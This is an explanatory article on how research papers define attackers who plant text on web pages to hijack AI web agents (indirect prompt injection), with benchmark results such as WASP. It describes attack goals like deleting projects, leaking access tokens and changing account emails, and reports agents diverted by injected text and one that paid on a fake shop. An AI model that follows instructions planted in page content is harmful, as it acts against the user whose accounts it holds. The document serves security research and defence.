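# What threat models for web agents assume about an attacker who can write on web pages

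## What is a web agent, and what does a threat model say about its attacker?

A web agent is an AI model, with the software around it, that reads web pages and acts on them to carry out a user's task, such as finding a flight or posting a question on a forum. The agent opens pages, clicks buttons and fills in forms, often inside the user's logged-in accounts. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) lists Perplexity's Comet, Claude in Chrome and Gemini in Chrome among the current products. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) uses the term more widely, to include chatbots that search the web and small programs that pull product data out of shop listings.

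People the user has never met write much of what a web agent reads, such as product descriptions, reviews and forum posts. Any of them could write something meant for the agent rather than for human readers. Researchers who study this danger begin with a threat model, an explicit statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. One common set of assumptions is that the attacker can put text on pages through ordinary user content, can make that text take effect only under a condition such as a certain web address, and knows the usual actions that agents perform. *Poison Once, Exploit Forever* (Zou, Dong and colleagues, 2026) states all three assumptions and lists things its attacker cannot do.

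### The agent's loop

A layer of code called the harness shows the model the page and carries out the actions the model chooses in the browser. Google's developer documentation for its Computer Use tool describes the cycle in four steps. First, the developer's program sends the model the user's request and a screenshot. Second, the model replies with a suggested action, such as a click at a given position. Third, the program performs that action in the browser, unless a safety check blocks it or the user declines to confirm it. Fourth, the program sends the model a new screenshot and the page's current address, and the model chooses again. The cycle repeats until the task is finished or something else stops it.

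Academic work often uses a more formal version of the same loop. In *WebArena*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) built working copies of a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and a store-management system so that researchers could test agents without touching live websites. In their notation, the agent at step $t$ takes an action $a_t$ based on the user's request $i$, the current observation $o_t$, and all its earlier actions and observations. The action changes the website's state to $s_{t+1}$, and the agent receives a new observation $o_{t+1}$.

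The dependence on earlier observations matters for security because text that the agent read on its second page can still be among the model's inputs when it decides what to do on its tenth. For example, the harness that Zou and colleagues used keeps every previous observation and action in the conversation.

An observation in WebArena contains the page's URL, the open tabs and the content of the page in front, given as raw HTML, a screenshot or an accessibility tree. The accessibility tree is a trimmed version of the page's structure that browsers provide for assistive technology such as screen readers. It gives each element's role (a link, say), its text and a few properties. The harness also puts a number in front of each element so that the model can refer to it. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, an "Add to Cart" button has the number 1582. The model answers with the word "click"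 and that number, and the harness finds the button and presses it. An agent that works from screenshots names a position on the screen instead. The action space, meaning the fixed set of actions an agent can issue, also includes typing, scrolling, switching tabs and going to an address.

Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* that a looping agent's future actions are not specified until it observes the page. This lets the agent handle a sold-out item or an unfamiliar form, but it also lets a stranger's text influence the next action, because the model reads that text as it decides what to do.

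Agents have become good enough at this for people to give them real tasks. The best GPT-4 agent that Zhou and colleagues tested in 2023 completed 14.41% of their tasks, against 78.24% for humans. Chow and colleagues used 581 tasks from a later, manually audited version of the same benchmark. A simple agent that operates a browser in a loop completed 55.1% of them, and their own design, which writes its plan before it sees any page, completed 77.8%. The two sets of tasks differ, so the scores are only roughly comparable, but they show a clear improvement.

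### Why a stranger's text and the site's button look alike

For example, a dishonest seller might list an electric kettle on a marketplace where anyone can sell. The seller has an ordinary account and can edit only the kettle's product description. A shopper asks an agent to buy a well-reviewed kettle for less than $40, and the agent opens this seller's listing along with several others.

A text-based harness passes a web page to the model as a long list of lines. In Zou and colleagues' setup, each element that the agent can click or type into gets a line with a number, a type and a label. Ordinary prose also gets a line, tagged as static text. The model can therefore distinguish a button from a paragraph, but it has no reliable way to identify who wrote the paragraph. The marketplace's returns policy, the seller's description and a customer's review all arrive as static text, in the same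 list and from the same address. Iqbal writes that an advertisement and the site's checkout button are "both just text" after the harness has converted the page.

Browsers have long kept the parties on a page apart, and Iqbal explains why the existing protections fail for web agents. The same-origin policy stops one site's code from reading or acting on another site's content, but a harness that flattens the page into one text erases the boundary between sites. Websites also sanitise what users post by stripping out anything a browser would run as code. This keeps the kettle seller from planting a script, but it leaves plain sentences untouched because they contain no code. Browsers also ask for permission before they open the camera or allow certain pop-ups, on the assumption that a human is looking at the page. Text that a browser would only display can lead an agent to press buttons with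 the user's authority.

The harness can't simply mark which text to trust. Developers put separators between the different inputs, but Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* that the model still processes everything as one continuous sequence. That sequence combines the developer's instructions and the user's request, which the designers trust, with page content that nobody has vetted. The agent also can't ignore what strangers write. Chow and colleagues observe, for example, that an agent must read product reviews to summarise them.

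In indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in content that the agent reads, so that the agent acts on them as if they came from the user. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the concept. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the language model. Greshake and colleagues argued that a model which retrieves outside text blurs the line between data and instructions, so someone with no access to the model can steer it by writing text where it will read. They tested this on real products and on test applications. One of the products was the Bing Chat sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser, which could read the page the user had open. They found that instructions on the page affected the model even when the user could not see them.

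NIST (2025), the US standards institute, draws the same distinction in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The attacker is the model's primary user in direct prompt injection and a third party in indirect prompt injection, which often harms the user. Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 papers on prompt injection attacks up to October 2025, 17 on the direct kind and 20 on the indirect kind.

### The parts of a threat model

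A threat model typically consists of assumptions about the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities, according to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences in machine learning. Papers on web agents usually also state which parties are trusted and what the threat model leaves out.

**Goals.** NIST sorts an attacker's aims into violations of availability (the system stops being useful), integrity (it does what the attacker wants) and privacy (it gives away information). The kettle seller could pursue any of these, but the profit motive suggests an integrity goal. Attacks in 30 of the 37 papers that Wang and colleagues reviewed also have integrity goals.

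Chow and colleagues distinguish two kinds of attacks on integrity. In control-flow hijacking, injected text makes the agent do things outside the user's task, such as opening the account settings and sending private data elsewhere. In outcome manipulation, the task stays the same but its result changes. For example, the agent still buys a kettle, but it chooses the seller's counterfeit instead of the one the shopper named. Chow and colleagues aim to prevent hijacking and put outcome manipulation out of scope. This choice is defensible because hijacking can do far more damage, but it excludes what a dishonest seller most obviously wants.

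A seller who describes a plastic kettle as steel would deceive a shopper as easily as an agent. *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (2026) excludes such false content and covers only attacks on the model or the agent's architecture. It does cover a review that gets the agent to ignore the user's budget and buy a $2,000 pair of headphones. The distinction is less clear for fake shops, which deceive people as well as agents. Iqbal recounts a test in which researchers built an imitation of Walmart's online shop and told Comet to order an Apple Watch there. Comet sometimes filled in the user's stored address and card details and paid within seconds.

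**Knowledge.** NIST defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including the training data and the model's architecture. For a language model, the important knowledge is the parameters, which let an attacker calculate how a change in the text would change the model's output. A black-box attacker has little or no such knowledge and at most can send the system inputs and see its outputs. NIST calls everything in between "gray-box". Researchers study white-box attackers to learn how a system performs in the worst case, while black-box attackers are closer to what an outsider could really do. Of the 37 attack papers reviewed by Wang and colleagues, 28 assume black-box access and 9 assume white-box access.

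The kettle seller is a black-box attacker and would not normally know even which model a given shopper's agent runs on. But the term "black-box" covers both an attacker who gets a single guess and one who can try a thousand versions of a text on a copy of the same agent product.

**Capabilities and trust.** What the attacker can change depends on whom the researchers trust. Chow and colleagues trust the website's operator and the company that provides the model, and they name commenters, reviewers, forum users, third-party sellers and advertisers as possible attackers. Iqbal's attacker is also a third party, who controls some of the content on a page and has no special access to the user, the agent or the site. But Iqbal trusts whatever the site's own server delivers, and treats frames and scripts from third parties as untrusted. A marketplace normally stores its sellers' descriptions and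 serves them itself. On a plain reading, then, Iqbal would trust the kettle seller's description, even though Chow and colleagues would count the seller as an attacker.

Iqbal is stricter about the model. Iqbal trusts the user, the browser and the harness, but not the model's judgement, and assumes that an attacker can persuade the model to follow any instruction it reads. Most experimental studies try to measure how often that persuasion works.

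The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. The rate can vary a good deal depending on what researchers count as a case and as a success. For one model that Zou and colleagues tested, it was 13.5% over all test cases and 17.9% over only those in which the agent had come across the injected text. Iqbal reports that 12.8% of attacks got past the planning stage of a new defence, against 73.1% for a conventional planner. But with that defence in place, an attack that gets past the planner can at most produce a request for the user's consent, which many other researchers would not count as a success.

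### What Zou and colleagues grant and deny

Zou and colleagues describe a threat model for agents with memory. Such an agent stores a record of each task, and when a new task resembles an old one, the harness gives the old record to the model as context. In the version they studied, the record contains every page the agent observed, word for word, so it would include the kettle seller's description. They tested whether text that an agent reads during one task can affect a later task on a different website, using local copies of websites and no real users. In their example, a shopper buys a red guitar and then looks for reviews of it on Reddit. The attacker wants to sell or promote a product.

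An appendix to the paper lists what this attacker can and cannot do. The table below groups all eight items by topic.

| Concerning | The attacker can | The attacker cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Text on pages | Put arbitrary text into web pages through user content, such as product descriptions and forum posts | (no item) |
| Conditions | Write text that depends on something the agent can observe, such as a URL pattern or the content of a page | (no item) |
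| The agent | Know the general structure of web agents and their common actions (goto, click, type, scroll) | Alter the model's architecture, its weights or its system prompts |
| The user | Know what types of websites the agent may visit and what tasks are common, such as shopping or browsing forums | Know which specific tasks the user will request, or when |
| The memory | (no item) | Directly access or modify the memory database; know what the agent's memory holds from other sessions |

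In the kettle example, the seller can write anything in the description. The seller also knows in general that shopping agents click and type, and that people who buy things online often look for opinions on a forum. But the seller doesn't know whether this particular shopper's agent will visit the page, on what day, what the shopper will ask it to do next week, or what it already has in memory from last month.

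Zou and colleagues assume that the system retrieves old records from memory by how similar their meaning is to the current task. Their attacker can write a description that is likely to be retrieved for certain kinds of task, but cannot guarantee that it will be.

The entry about the model forbids altering the weights and the system prompt but does not address reading them. For a closed commercial model the difference hardly matters, because outsiders cannot read the weights anyway. But Zou and colleagues also tested models whose weights anyone can download, and their experiments used an adapted version of an already published system prompt. A stricter list would have dealt with reading and altering separately.

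The appendix also names six things as out of scope:

- **Direct prompt injection**, where the attacker works through the system prompt or through calls to the model's programming interface.
- **Direct memory access**, where an attack requires reading from or writing to the memory database.
- **Consolidated memory**, where the agent keeps summaries or abstractions of its past tasks in place of the raw record.
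- **Infrastructure attacks** on the operating system, the network or the browser, such as intercepting traffic between the user and a site.
- **Multi-agent or shared memory**, where several users draw on one store and information could leak from one to another.
- **Intentional user behaviour**, where the user deliberately tells the agent to do something malicious.

Excluding direct memory access and shared memory makes the attacker weaker, so a successful attack is harder to dismiss. Zou and colleagues count the weaker attacker in their favour. They criticise earlier studies of memory attacks for letting the attacker write directly into the database or share a memory with the victim. They consider shared memory unrealistic because users typically have their own.

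Another reason Zou and colleagues excluded consolidated memory is that testing the many combinations of summarising, retrieving and updating would have taken too many resources. They acknowledge that many deployed systems do summarise what they store. A summary of last month's shopping might drop the strange sentences in the kettle's description, or it might keep them and lose the context that would have made them look suspicious. The experiments do not settle which, so the reported success rates apply to agents that reread their old pages in full.

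## Why are the attacker's powers written down?

Zou and colleagues report a 13.5% attack success rate for one model, assuming the attacker cannot directly access the agent's memory database. An attacker who could write to the database might succeed much more often against the same agent on the same tasks, so the rate is hard to interpret without a list of the attacker's powers.

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey that covers attacks on AI systems such as robots, calls success rates "meaningful only under a defined threat model" and warns against comparing them directly across different threat models or goals. In *WASP*, a benchmark of attacks on web agents, Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) compared an attacker who knew what the user had asked the agent to do with one who did not. Without that knowledge, the share of cases in which injected text diverted the agent fell from 50% to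 32.1% for Claude Sonnet 3.7, and from 22.6% to 7.1% for GPT-4o. Both models are old now, but neither changed between the two measurements. Someone who found the 22.6% in one paper and the 7.1% in another might well conclude that the first paper had tested a much more vulnerable agent.

### What a defence promises

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* treats a threat model as part of the defence because it specifies the conditions under which the defence is supposed to work. Without one, a claim of security is either impossible to disprove or trivially false. Suppose a developer says that a shopping agent is "secure against prompt injection", and a critic shows that someone who can rewrite the model's parameters can make it buy anything. The developer can reply that the claim never covered that attacker, and can give the same reply to the next counterexample. If the developer meant the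 claim to cover every possible attacker, it was false before anyone tested it. Listing the attacker's powers in advance settles which experiments count as tests of the claim.

The list also limits what a critic can claim. The guide gives the example of a defence claimed to withstand image changes up to a certain size, under one measure of size. A researcher who gets past it with changes that are small under a different measure has learned something useful about its limits, but has not broken it. Similarly, a kettle seller who gets the agent to choose a counterfeit has not broken Chow and colleagues' defence, which never covered outcome manipulation.

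A written threat model can still assume too weak an attacker. The guide says there is no justification for studying attackers who are unaware of the defence. It says that stopping them is a bare minimum and does not suggest the defence will stop anyone else.

Even a mathematical proof applies only to the attacker defined in it. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives machine-checked verdicts on 25 small example agents, all of which fix their plan before reading any untrusted content. In one example, an assistant sends email replies for a user, Alice, who approves the exact text of each reply. The assistant's memory also holds a private value, and an attacker's email gets the model to try to send it. A monitor outside the model blocks the message unless the private value happens to be identical to the reply Alice approved.

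An attacker who sees only the content and order of messages learns nothing about the private value, because exactly one message arrives, containing the approved reply, whatever the value is. But the message arrives one step earlier when the value matches the reply, so an attacker who can also observe timing learns whether they match. Dongol proves that this agent is secure against the first attacker and insecure against the second.

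### Named attackers in web security

Web security researchers were naming their attackers well before web agents existed. Akhawe, Barth and colleagues defined three of them in *Towards a Formal Foundation of Web Security* (2010):

- **The web attacker** runs a malicious website that the user visits, but sees no network traffic except what reaches the attacker's own servers.
- **The active network attacker** can also read, block and forge unencrypted traffic between other parties.
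- **The gadget attacker** has the web attacker's powers and can also put limited kinds of content into honest websites, such as a link in a blog comment or an image in a forum post.

The gadget attacker is the closest ancestor of the kettle seller, who likewise writes on somebody else's site.

Akhawe and colleagues typically asked how powerful an attacker had to be to defeat a security mechanism, rather than whether it was secure. They modeled the web's rules in a form that software could search for attacks, and used this model to check five mechanisms. They found a vulnerability in each, three of them previously unknown. Other researchers had checked one of the five with the same software and concluded that it was secure, but those researchers' model of the web left out redirects, which the attack relied on.

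The paper assumes that the user might visit the attacker's site, because attackers can buy visitors. In an earlier study, some of the same researchers had bought more than 50,000 ad impressions for $30. The paper describes its assumptions about the user as the most delicate part. If researchers assume nothing, the user might send the attacker a password, which defeats most defences, but if they assume too much, they miss practical attacks. Akhawe and colleagues settled on a user who is "not confused", who reads the address bar correctly and never mistakes the attacker's site for an honest one. The paper's attackers are still useful for studying web agents, but it is hard to assume that an agent is "not confused", given that Comet bought a watch from a fake Walmart store.

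### Does the attacker need the agent?

Some experiments give the attacker so much power that the attack would work without an agent. Several earlier studies of web agents let the attacker change anything on a page. Evtimov and colleagues object that someone who controls the form fields on a shop's checkout page "need not hijack a web agent" to collect visitors' credit card numbers. The attacker receives the numbers whether a person or an agent types them. If an experiment has this attacker hijack an agent to steal a card number, the attack might succeed every time without showing how much danger agents add.

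Iqbal's threat model covers only attacks that the attacker cannot carry out without the agent. Whether an attack qualifies depends on what the browser lets the attacker's content do. Plain text cannot click anything or read the rest of the page, so an attacker who controls only text needs the agent to do either. A script that runs in the shop's own page can do both without the agent. A script inside a frame from another site can click and read only within that frame, because the same-origin policy blocks its access to the rest of the page.

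The same party can need the agent for one goal but not for another. In one of Iqbal's case studies, a shop's checkout page contains a payment company's frame, which holds the card fields. The company normally receives the card number, but it cannot see what is in the cart. When the company's form has a field for the item names, a conventional agent reads them from the shop's part of the page and types them in.

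By this reasoning, even an attacker who owns a website can need the agent. A dishonest shop can collect card numbers from its own checkout page without the agent, but the same-origin policy stops it from reading the shopper's email. An agent logged in to both the shop and the email account could carry text between them. So the checkout argument rules out stealing card numbers from the attacker's own checkout as a goal, but not every study with a hostile website. Evtimov and colleagues call the assumption of full control over a site "quite strong" and ask researchers to test more restricted attackers as well. Iqbal excludes hostile site owners by separately assuming that the site is honest.

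The test also distinguishes between the kettle seller's options. The seller can profit from calling a plastic kettle steel even when no agent is involved, but needs the agent to spend more than the shopper's $40 limit.

Dongol uses a related comparison, with a reference agent that has the same plan and monitor as the real agent but whose model never follows instructions in untrusted text. A leak counts against the real agent only if the reference agent does not have it too. For example, suppose Alice has told her assistant to send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. If an attacker obtains the calendar through an injected instruction, the leak does not count, because an ordinary meeting request would have produced the same calendar. If the attacker obtains a password reset code this way, the leak does count, because no email would make the reference agent send one.

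The two tests can give different results. In the calendar example, the attack could meet Iqbal's condition because the attacker needs Alice's assistant, but the attacker doesn't need to hijack it. Even a monitor that blocks every action passes Dongol's test, as Dongol points out, so researchers have to check separately that the agent can still do its job.

### Realistic attackers and worst-case attackers

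Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) observe in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that disagreements about whether a defence works are often disagreements about the threat model. The main disagreement is over how much power to grant an attacker who needs the agent to carry out the attack.

Some researchers want the attacker to resemble a real one. Evtimov and colleagues complain that existing tests either use unrealistic scenarios or give the attacker "too much power". Because most web agents are closed products, they consider it unrealistic to assume that the attacker has full knowledge of the agent, and they limit their own attacker to things like posts and comments. Zixuan Wang, Hao Li and colleagues (2026), who propose a way to train agents to resist injected text in *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning*, object to the assumption that attackers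 can modify the agent's surroundings however they like. They think this overstates what attackers can do and cannot accurately reflect how an agent would perform in the real world.

There is some evidence that researchers tend to overstate the attacker's powers. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry and compared their answers with the threat models of the six most studied attacks on machine learning. All six attacks were relevant to some real systems, but the research often assumed that attackers could alter more of the training data, or send more queries to the model, than companies usually allow. The survey did not cover web agents, where the attacker's access comes from public web pages and not from a company's data. In research on prompt injection, Wang and colleagues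 found a gradual move from white-box attacks, which they consider impractical, towards black-box attacks on agents.

"Realistic" is a vague word, though, and papers use it differently. Zixuan Wang and colleagues grant their attacker only "realistic attack surfaces", but their threat model gives only examples, such as web pages and inbox messages, so a reader can't tell whether a pop-up window would count. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), an influential paper on attacks against image classifiers, also calls for a realistic threat model, but means nearly the opposite. It warns against unrealistic constraints on the attacker, such as an artificial limit on computing power.

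The other group wants the strongest attacker that the threat model allows. Xilong Wang, John Bloch and colleagues (2025), in *WebInject*, assume an attacker who controls the page and has the model's parameters. They justify assuming access to the parameters by saying that many models are open and that it lets them analyse worst-case security. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argue that a defence should face the "strongest possible attacker", one who adapts to the defence and has plenty of computing power. They want to know whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break. If a cluster of GPUs can defeat a defence in a day, they don't consider it secure, since a real attacker could rent the same cluster. They compare this standard with cryptography, where formal definitions of security cover every attacker within a stated limit on computation.

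Iqbal assumes that an attacker can persuade the model to do anything. A defence built on this assumption doesn't fail when somebody discovers a more persuasive wording.

Researchers who assume the worst case still need to list the attacker's powers, because a worst case is always the worst within some set of limits, and readers have to know what those limits are. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* notes that an attacker with no limits could flip bits in the model's parameters. No defence against misleading inputs would work against that. Even Iqbal's endlessly persuasive attacker cannot run a script in the shop's own page.

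### Measuring a risk and proving a guarantee

Much of this disagreement comes from the fact that the two groups often want to answer different questions. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the set of texts that an attacker with certain powers could write, and let $s(a)$ be the probability that text $a$ succeeds against a given agent. A guarantee concerns the most successful text in the set:

$$\max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} s(a)$$

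An estimate of risk concerns the average over the texts that real attackers write, whose distribution we can call $D$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim D}[s(a)]$$

Granting the attacker more powers makes $\mathcal{A}$ larger, so the maximum cannot fall. A defence that withstands a powerful attacker therefore also withstands any attacker with only some of those powers. Overestimating the attacker's powers is safe when proving a guarantee, but it distorts an estimate of average risk by adding attacks to $D$ that nobody can carry out.

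Estimating an average and finding a worst case also require different methods. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* notes that a few hundred random samples are often enough to estimate an average, but that sampling is a poor way to find a worst case. If a system fails once in a billion times, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, so testers have to search for it deliberately.

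A study that demonstrates an attack has reason to assume a weak attacker instead, because an attack that works for a weak attacker will also work for a stronger one. Zou and colleagues could therefore count their attacker's weakness in their favour, while Iqbal, who was testing a defence, assumed a model that would accept any claim as true. Zixuan Wang and colleagues propose a defence but still prefer a restricted attacker, though they concede that an attacker with unlimited control over the environment is helpful for validating defences.

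People sometimes use a number from one kind of study to answer the other kind of question. The more common mistake is to treat a benchmark score as a guarantee. Benchmarks usually contain a fixed set of attacks written before the defence existed. A low attack success rate shows resistance to those attacks, but Narisetty and colleagues write that people read it "as resistance to attackers". Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences with methods tuned to each one. Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but under the tuned attacks most of the rates rose above 90%. For two defences that rearrange or mark the text the model receives, attack success rates were as low as 1% against a benchmark's fixed attacks and above 95% against an adaptive attack. Both figures are correct, but the lower one is little evidence of how well the defences would resist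 a determined attacker.

Progent, which checks each of an agent's actions against explicit rules outside the model, held up better when Narisetty and colleagues tested it. It cut the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack they designed with the defence in mind had a success rate of 2.6%. They used one small model and one attack template, and they say the result does not establish that defences of this type are harder to beat.

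The reverse mistake is to treat a worst-case result as a forecast. Iqbal got the figure of 73.1% for a conventional planner after telling the model to behave like a compromised agent and follow injected instructions even when they conflicted with the user's task. When Iqbal reran 20 of the attacks that had failed, 18 succeeded in at least one of two further attempts, so most of the failures seem to have been due to chance. Giving the model that instruction is a sensible way to test whether a defence can contain a model that has already been fooled, but it doesn't measure how often an ordinary agent would be fooled.

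Even a realistic success rate is only part of a risk estimate, because it measures how often attacks succeed once they reach the agent. A shopper would also need to know how many sellers attempt such attacks and how much money a successful one would cost.

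## Where on a page can the attacker write?

An attack on a web agent can work only if the attacker gets something onto a page that the agent reads. Most pages have several authors, and each controls a different part. A marketplace page for a kettle might contain the marketplace's menus and buttons, the seller's description, customers' reviews, an advertisement for a rival kettle and a chat window that another company runs. *Prismata* (Villa and Tan, 2026), which describes a defence that limits what an agent can see and press, sorts such content by origin. Menus and account settings come from the site's developer, reviews from users, listings from hosted parties such as marketplace sellers, and advertisements from external parties.

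Any of these authors could be the attacker, but some can do far more than others. The table orders them by how much of the page they control.

| Attacker | Can write or change | Cannot change |
|---|---|---|
| A user who posts text | Their own posts, reviews and comments, with links or pictures where the site allows them | The layout, other users' posts, or the site's buttons and form fields |
| A marketplace seller | Their own listing, including its title, description and photos | The same things, or other sellers' listings |
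| An advertiser or embedded service with its own frame | Everything inside the frame, including code and hidden form fields | Anything outside the frame |
| A third party whose script runs in the page itself | Almost anything the visitor's browser shows, including the site's own text, buttons and forms | The site's server, beyond what the visitor's account can change |
| The site's owner | The whole page and the server behind it | Other websites, the user's browser or the agent |

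*WAInjectBench* also sorts attacks on web agents by threat model, in order to compare methods of detecting them.

### From comment boxes to scripts

The attacker in the first row usually needs only a free account. Evtimov and colleagues chose this attacker for their benchmark, WASP. On their copy of GitLab, a site where programmers store code and discuss bugs, the attacker can open an issue (a bug report or request) and post comments, but cannot rearrange the page, create a pop-up or edit anyone else's comments. *Heads of Security* (2026), which uses WASP to test a defence, states that most elements on the benchmark's pages are parts of the interface that no attacker can modify, such as the button that posts a comment.

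*Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who can do somewhat more. This attacker can post comments and reviews, buy advertisements, and write emails or shared documents that the agent might open, but cannot run code or take over the user's browser session. The attacker can also put words inside a picture, which an agent that works from screenshots would see but a harness that reads only the page's code would miss.

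User content also appears outside obvious places such as the review section. In an example from Villa and Tan, the part of a shopping site that holds the direct-message button also contains the user's display name, as the text description of a profile picture. People choose their own display names, so a researcher who assumes the site wrote everything outside the review section would miss some places where users can write.

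Researchers disagree about pop-ups. Evtimov and colleagues complain that studies which draw text over a page don't explain how an attacker could do this on an honest site. Villa and Tan test pop-ups because advertising platforms deliver them. But they assume that any code from the attacker stays inside a sandboxed frame, and a frame can draw only within its own rectangle. A pop-up that covers the site's own content would need help from a script outside the frame, such as the advertising platform's. An attacker with that help would belong in the fourth row of the table unless the platform offered such pop-ups to every advertiser.

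Sites routinely include other companies' scripts, for example to show advertisements or measure traffic. When such a script runs in the page itself, the browser gives it the same powers as the site's own scripts. On one real page, Iqbal found a "Buy Now" button that an advertiser's script had created in the site's own document. An attacker who controls such a script usually doesn't need an agent, so Iqbal leaves that attacker out of the threat model.

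A script that isn't malicious can still display an attacker's text. Iqbal built an example in which a comparison site shows quotes from four insurers, each supplied by the insurer's own script. One insurer's script also displays promotional text from brokers, and a dishonest broker uses it to steer AI assistants towards that insurer. A conventional planner, whose model Iqbal had told to follow injected instructions, opened that insurer's quote instead of the one the user had asked for. The broker can only write text, like a commenter, but the browser attributes that text to the site because a script put it in the site's own document.

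### The comparison with cross-site scripting

Cross-site scripting is an older attack in which someone gets code into a page on another person's site, for example by typing it into a comment box. If the site displays the comment without checking it, every visitor's browser runs the code as if it came from the site. The code can read the page, change it or act in the visitor's account. A commenter who succeeds at this moves from the first row of the table to the fourth.

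Sanitising what users post can prevent it from running as code in a browser, because web standards define what a browser treats as code. No similar definition separates an instruction to an agent from ordinary prose. An honest description of a kettle might tell the buyer to boil and empty it twice before using it, and a filter that removed every instruction would remove that too. Sanitising also commonly leaves links and pictures in place, because users have good reasons to post them.

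Villa and Tan call the version that targets agents "cross-site prompting". They point out that sandboxed frames confine an advertisement's code but don't keep its text out of the model's input.

A planted script is more dependable than planted text, because a browser runs the code it receives, while a model may ignore what it reads. But the script's authority is normally limited to the site where it runs, whereas an attacker whose text persuades an agent can use anything the agent can do, possibly including actions on other sites. The damage the same comment can do therefore depends on where the agent runs. Shapira and colleagues note that an agent installed as a browser extension works inside the user's own browser, with its logged-in accounts and sometimes its camera permissions. An agent in a remote, isolated browser starts with none of these.

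A site can fix a cross-site scripting vulnerability by sanitising properly, but stopping planted text requires changing the agent, or at least how the harness presents the page to it.

Many sites don't sanitise user input properly. Iqbal notes that cross-site scripting has ranked first or second on MITRE's annual list of the most dangerous software weaknesses every year since 2020. Villa and Tan assume that sites follow good practice, and they treat malicious code running on the trusted site as a separate, older problem. This is a sensible way to isolate the new danger, but on a site with a cross-site scripting vulnerability, anyone who can comment may be able to do much more than their threat model assumes.

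### WASP: what can a commenter achieve?

WASP tests what an attacker can achieve with posts and comments alone. Evtimov and colleagues used working copies of two sites, GitLab and a Reddit-style forum, and assumed a black-box attacker. They gave the attacker 21 goals, 12 on GitLab and nine on the forum, and checked that each was possible on the site. On GitLab, the goals include deleting the user's project, making the attacker one of its owners and sending an access token to the attacker's server. On the forum, they include changing the email address on the user's account and posting harassing comments. Evtimov and colleagues chose goals like these because some earlier tests counted an attack as successful if the agent only printed a harmless phrase.

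They paired each goal with two easy user tasks on the same site. The GitLab tasks were to comment on an issue and to give it a thumbs-up, and the forum tasks were to comment on a post and to upvote it. Each of the 42 pairs appeared in two formats, one with the attacker's instruction in plain text and one that relied on a link in the post, making 84 test cases.

The researchers measured success in two ways. Another AI model read the agent's reasoning and actions and judged whether the agent had started to pursue the attacker's goal. A program also checked the final state of the site, for example to see whether the email address had changed. The program's check doesn't depend on a model's judgement and is close to what a victim would care about.

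Across the agents, the text diverted the agent in 16.7% to 85.7% of cases, but the agent completed the attacker's goal in only 0% to 16.7%. The models date from 2024 and early 2025. The table gives some of the results.

| Model and setup | Agent diverted | Attacker's goal reached | User's task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, page as text | 32.1% | 1.2% | 82.1% |
| GPT-4o, page as text, with a warning in the system prompt | 16.7% | 0% | 86.9% |
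| GPT-4o-mini, page as text | 34.5% | 2.4% | 75.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, page as tool output | 53.6% | 0% | 29.8% |
| o1, page as tool output, developer's instructions in the "system" role | 85.7% | 16.7% | 70.2% |
| o1, page as tool output, developer's instructions in the "developer" role | 58.3% | 15.5% | 66.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 v2, screenshots | 58.3% | 6.0% | 56.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, screenshots | 53.6% | 3.6% | 60.7% |

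The attacker could write in the same places throughout, so the differences come from the agents. Changing the role that held the developer's instructions moved o1's diversion rate by 27 points. OpenAI had trained GPT-4o-mini to give text from tools the lowest priority, yet injected text diverted it more often in the harness that delivered the page as tool output. That harness also kept some earlier observations, while the other kept none, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training.

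Links also made a considerable difference. When GPT-4o saw both text and a marked-up screenshot, the attacker's text diverted it in 61.9% of cases in the format that relied on a link, compared with 23.8% for plain text. Saying that an attacker "can post comments" is therefore an incomplete description of the attacker's power unless it also specifies whether the site lets users post links.

#### Why did so few attacks finish?

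Evtimov and colleagues call the gap between the two measures "security by incompetence". They labelled GPT-4o's actions by hand for one user task. In nearly half the cases, the agent's first action after reading the text served the attacker. Sometimes the agent later returned to the user's task, but it also often got confused and pressed irrelevant buttons while its reasoning still described the attacker's goal. The attacker's goals usually took several steps, and these agents were bad at such tasks. On ordinary tasks from the same two sites, with no attack, none of the agents tested completed more than 21%.

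That protection disappears as agents improve. It was already weakening in these results, since o1, the best of the tested models at ordinary tasks, also completed the most attacks.

Attackers who didn't know the user's task diverted agents less often, but too few attacks were completed to show whether knowing the task helps an attacker finish. With a warning in the system prompt, attackers who knew the task completed three attacks in 84 cases against Claude Sonnet 3.7, and those who didn't completed none. Against GPT-4o, both kinds of attacker completed one in 84. In WASP, the attacker could often guess the task anyway, because people send an agent to a post to reply to it or vote on it.

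WASP starts each test by sending the agent to the page with the injected text. Its rates therefore leave out cases where an agent never opens the attacker's post, which would be most cases on a busy forum. Evtimov and colleagues also acknowledge that the benchmark covers only two sites and that its attacks vary little.

#### Newer models on the same test

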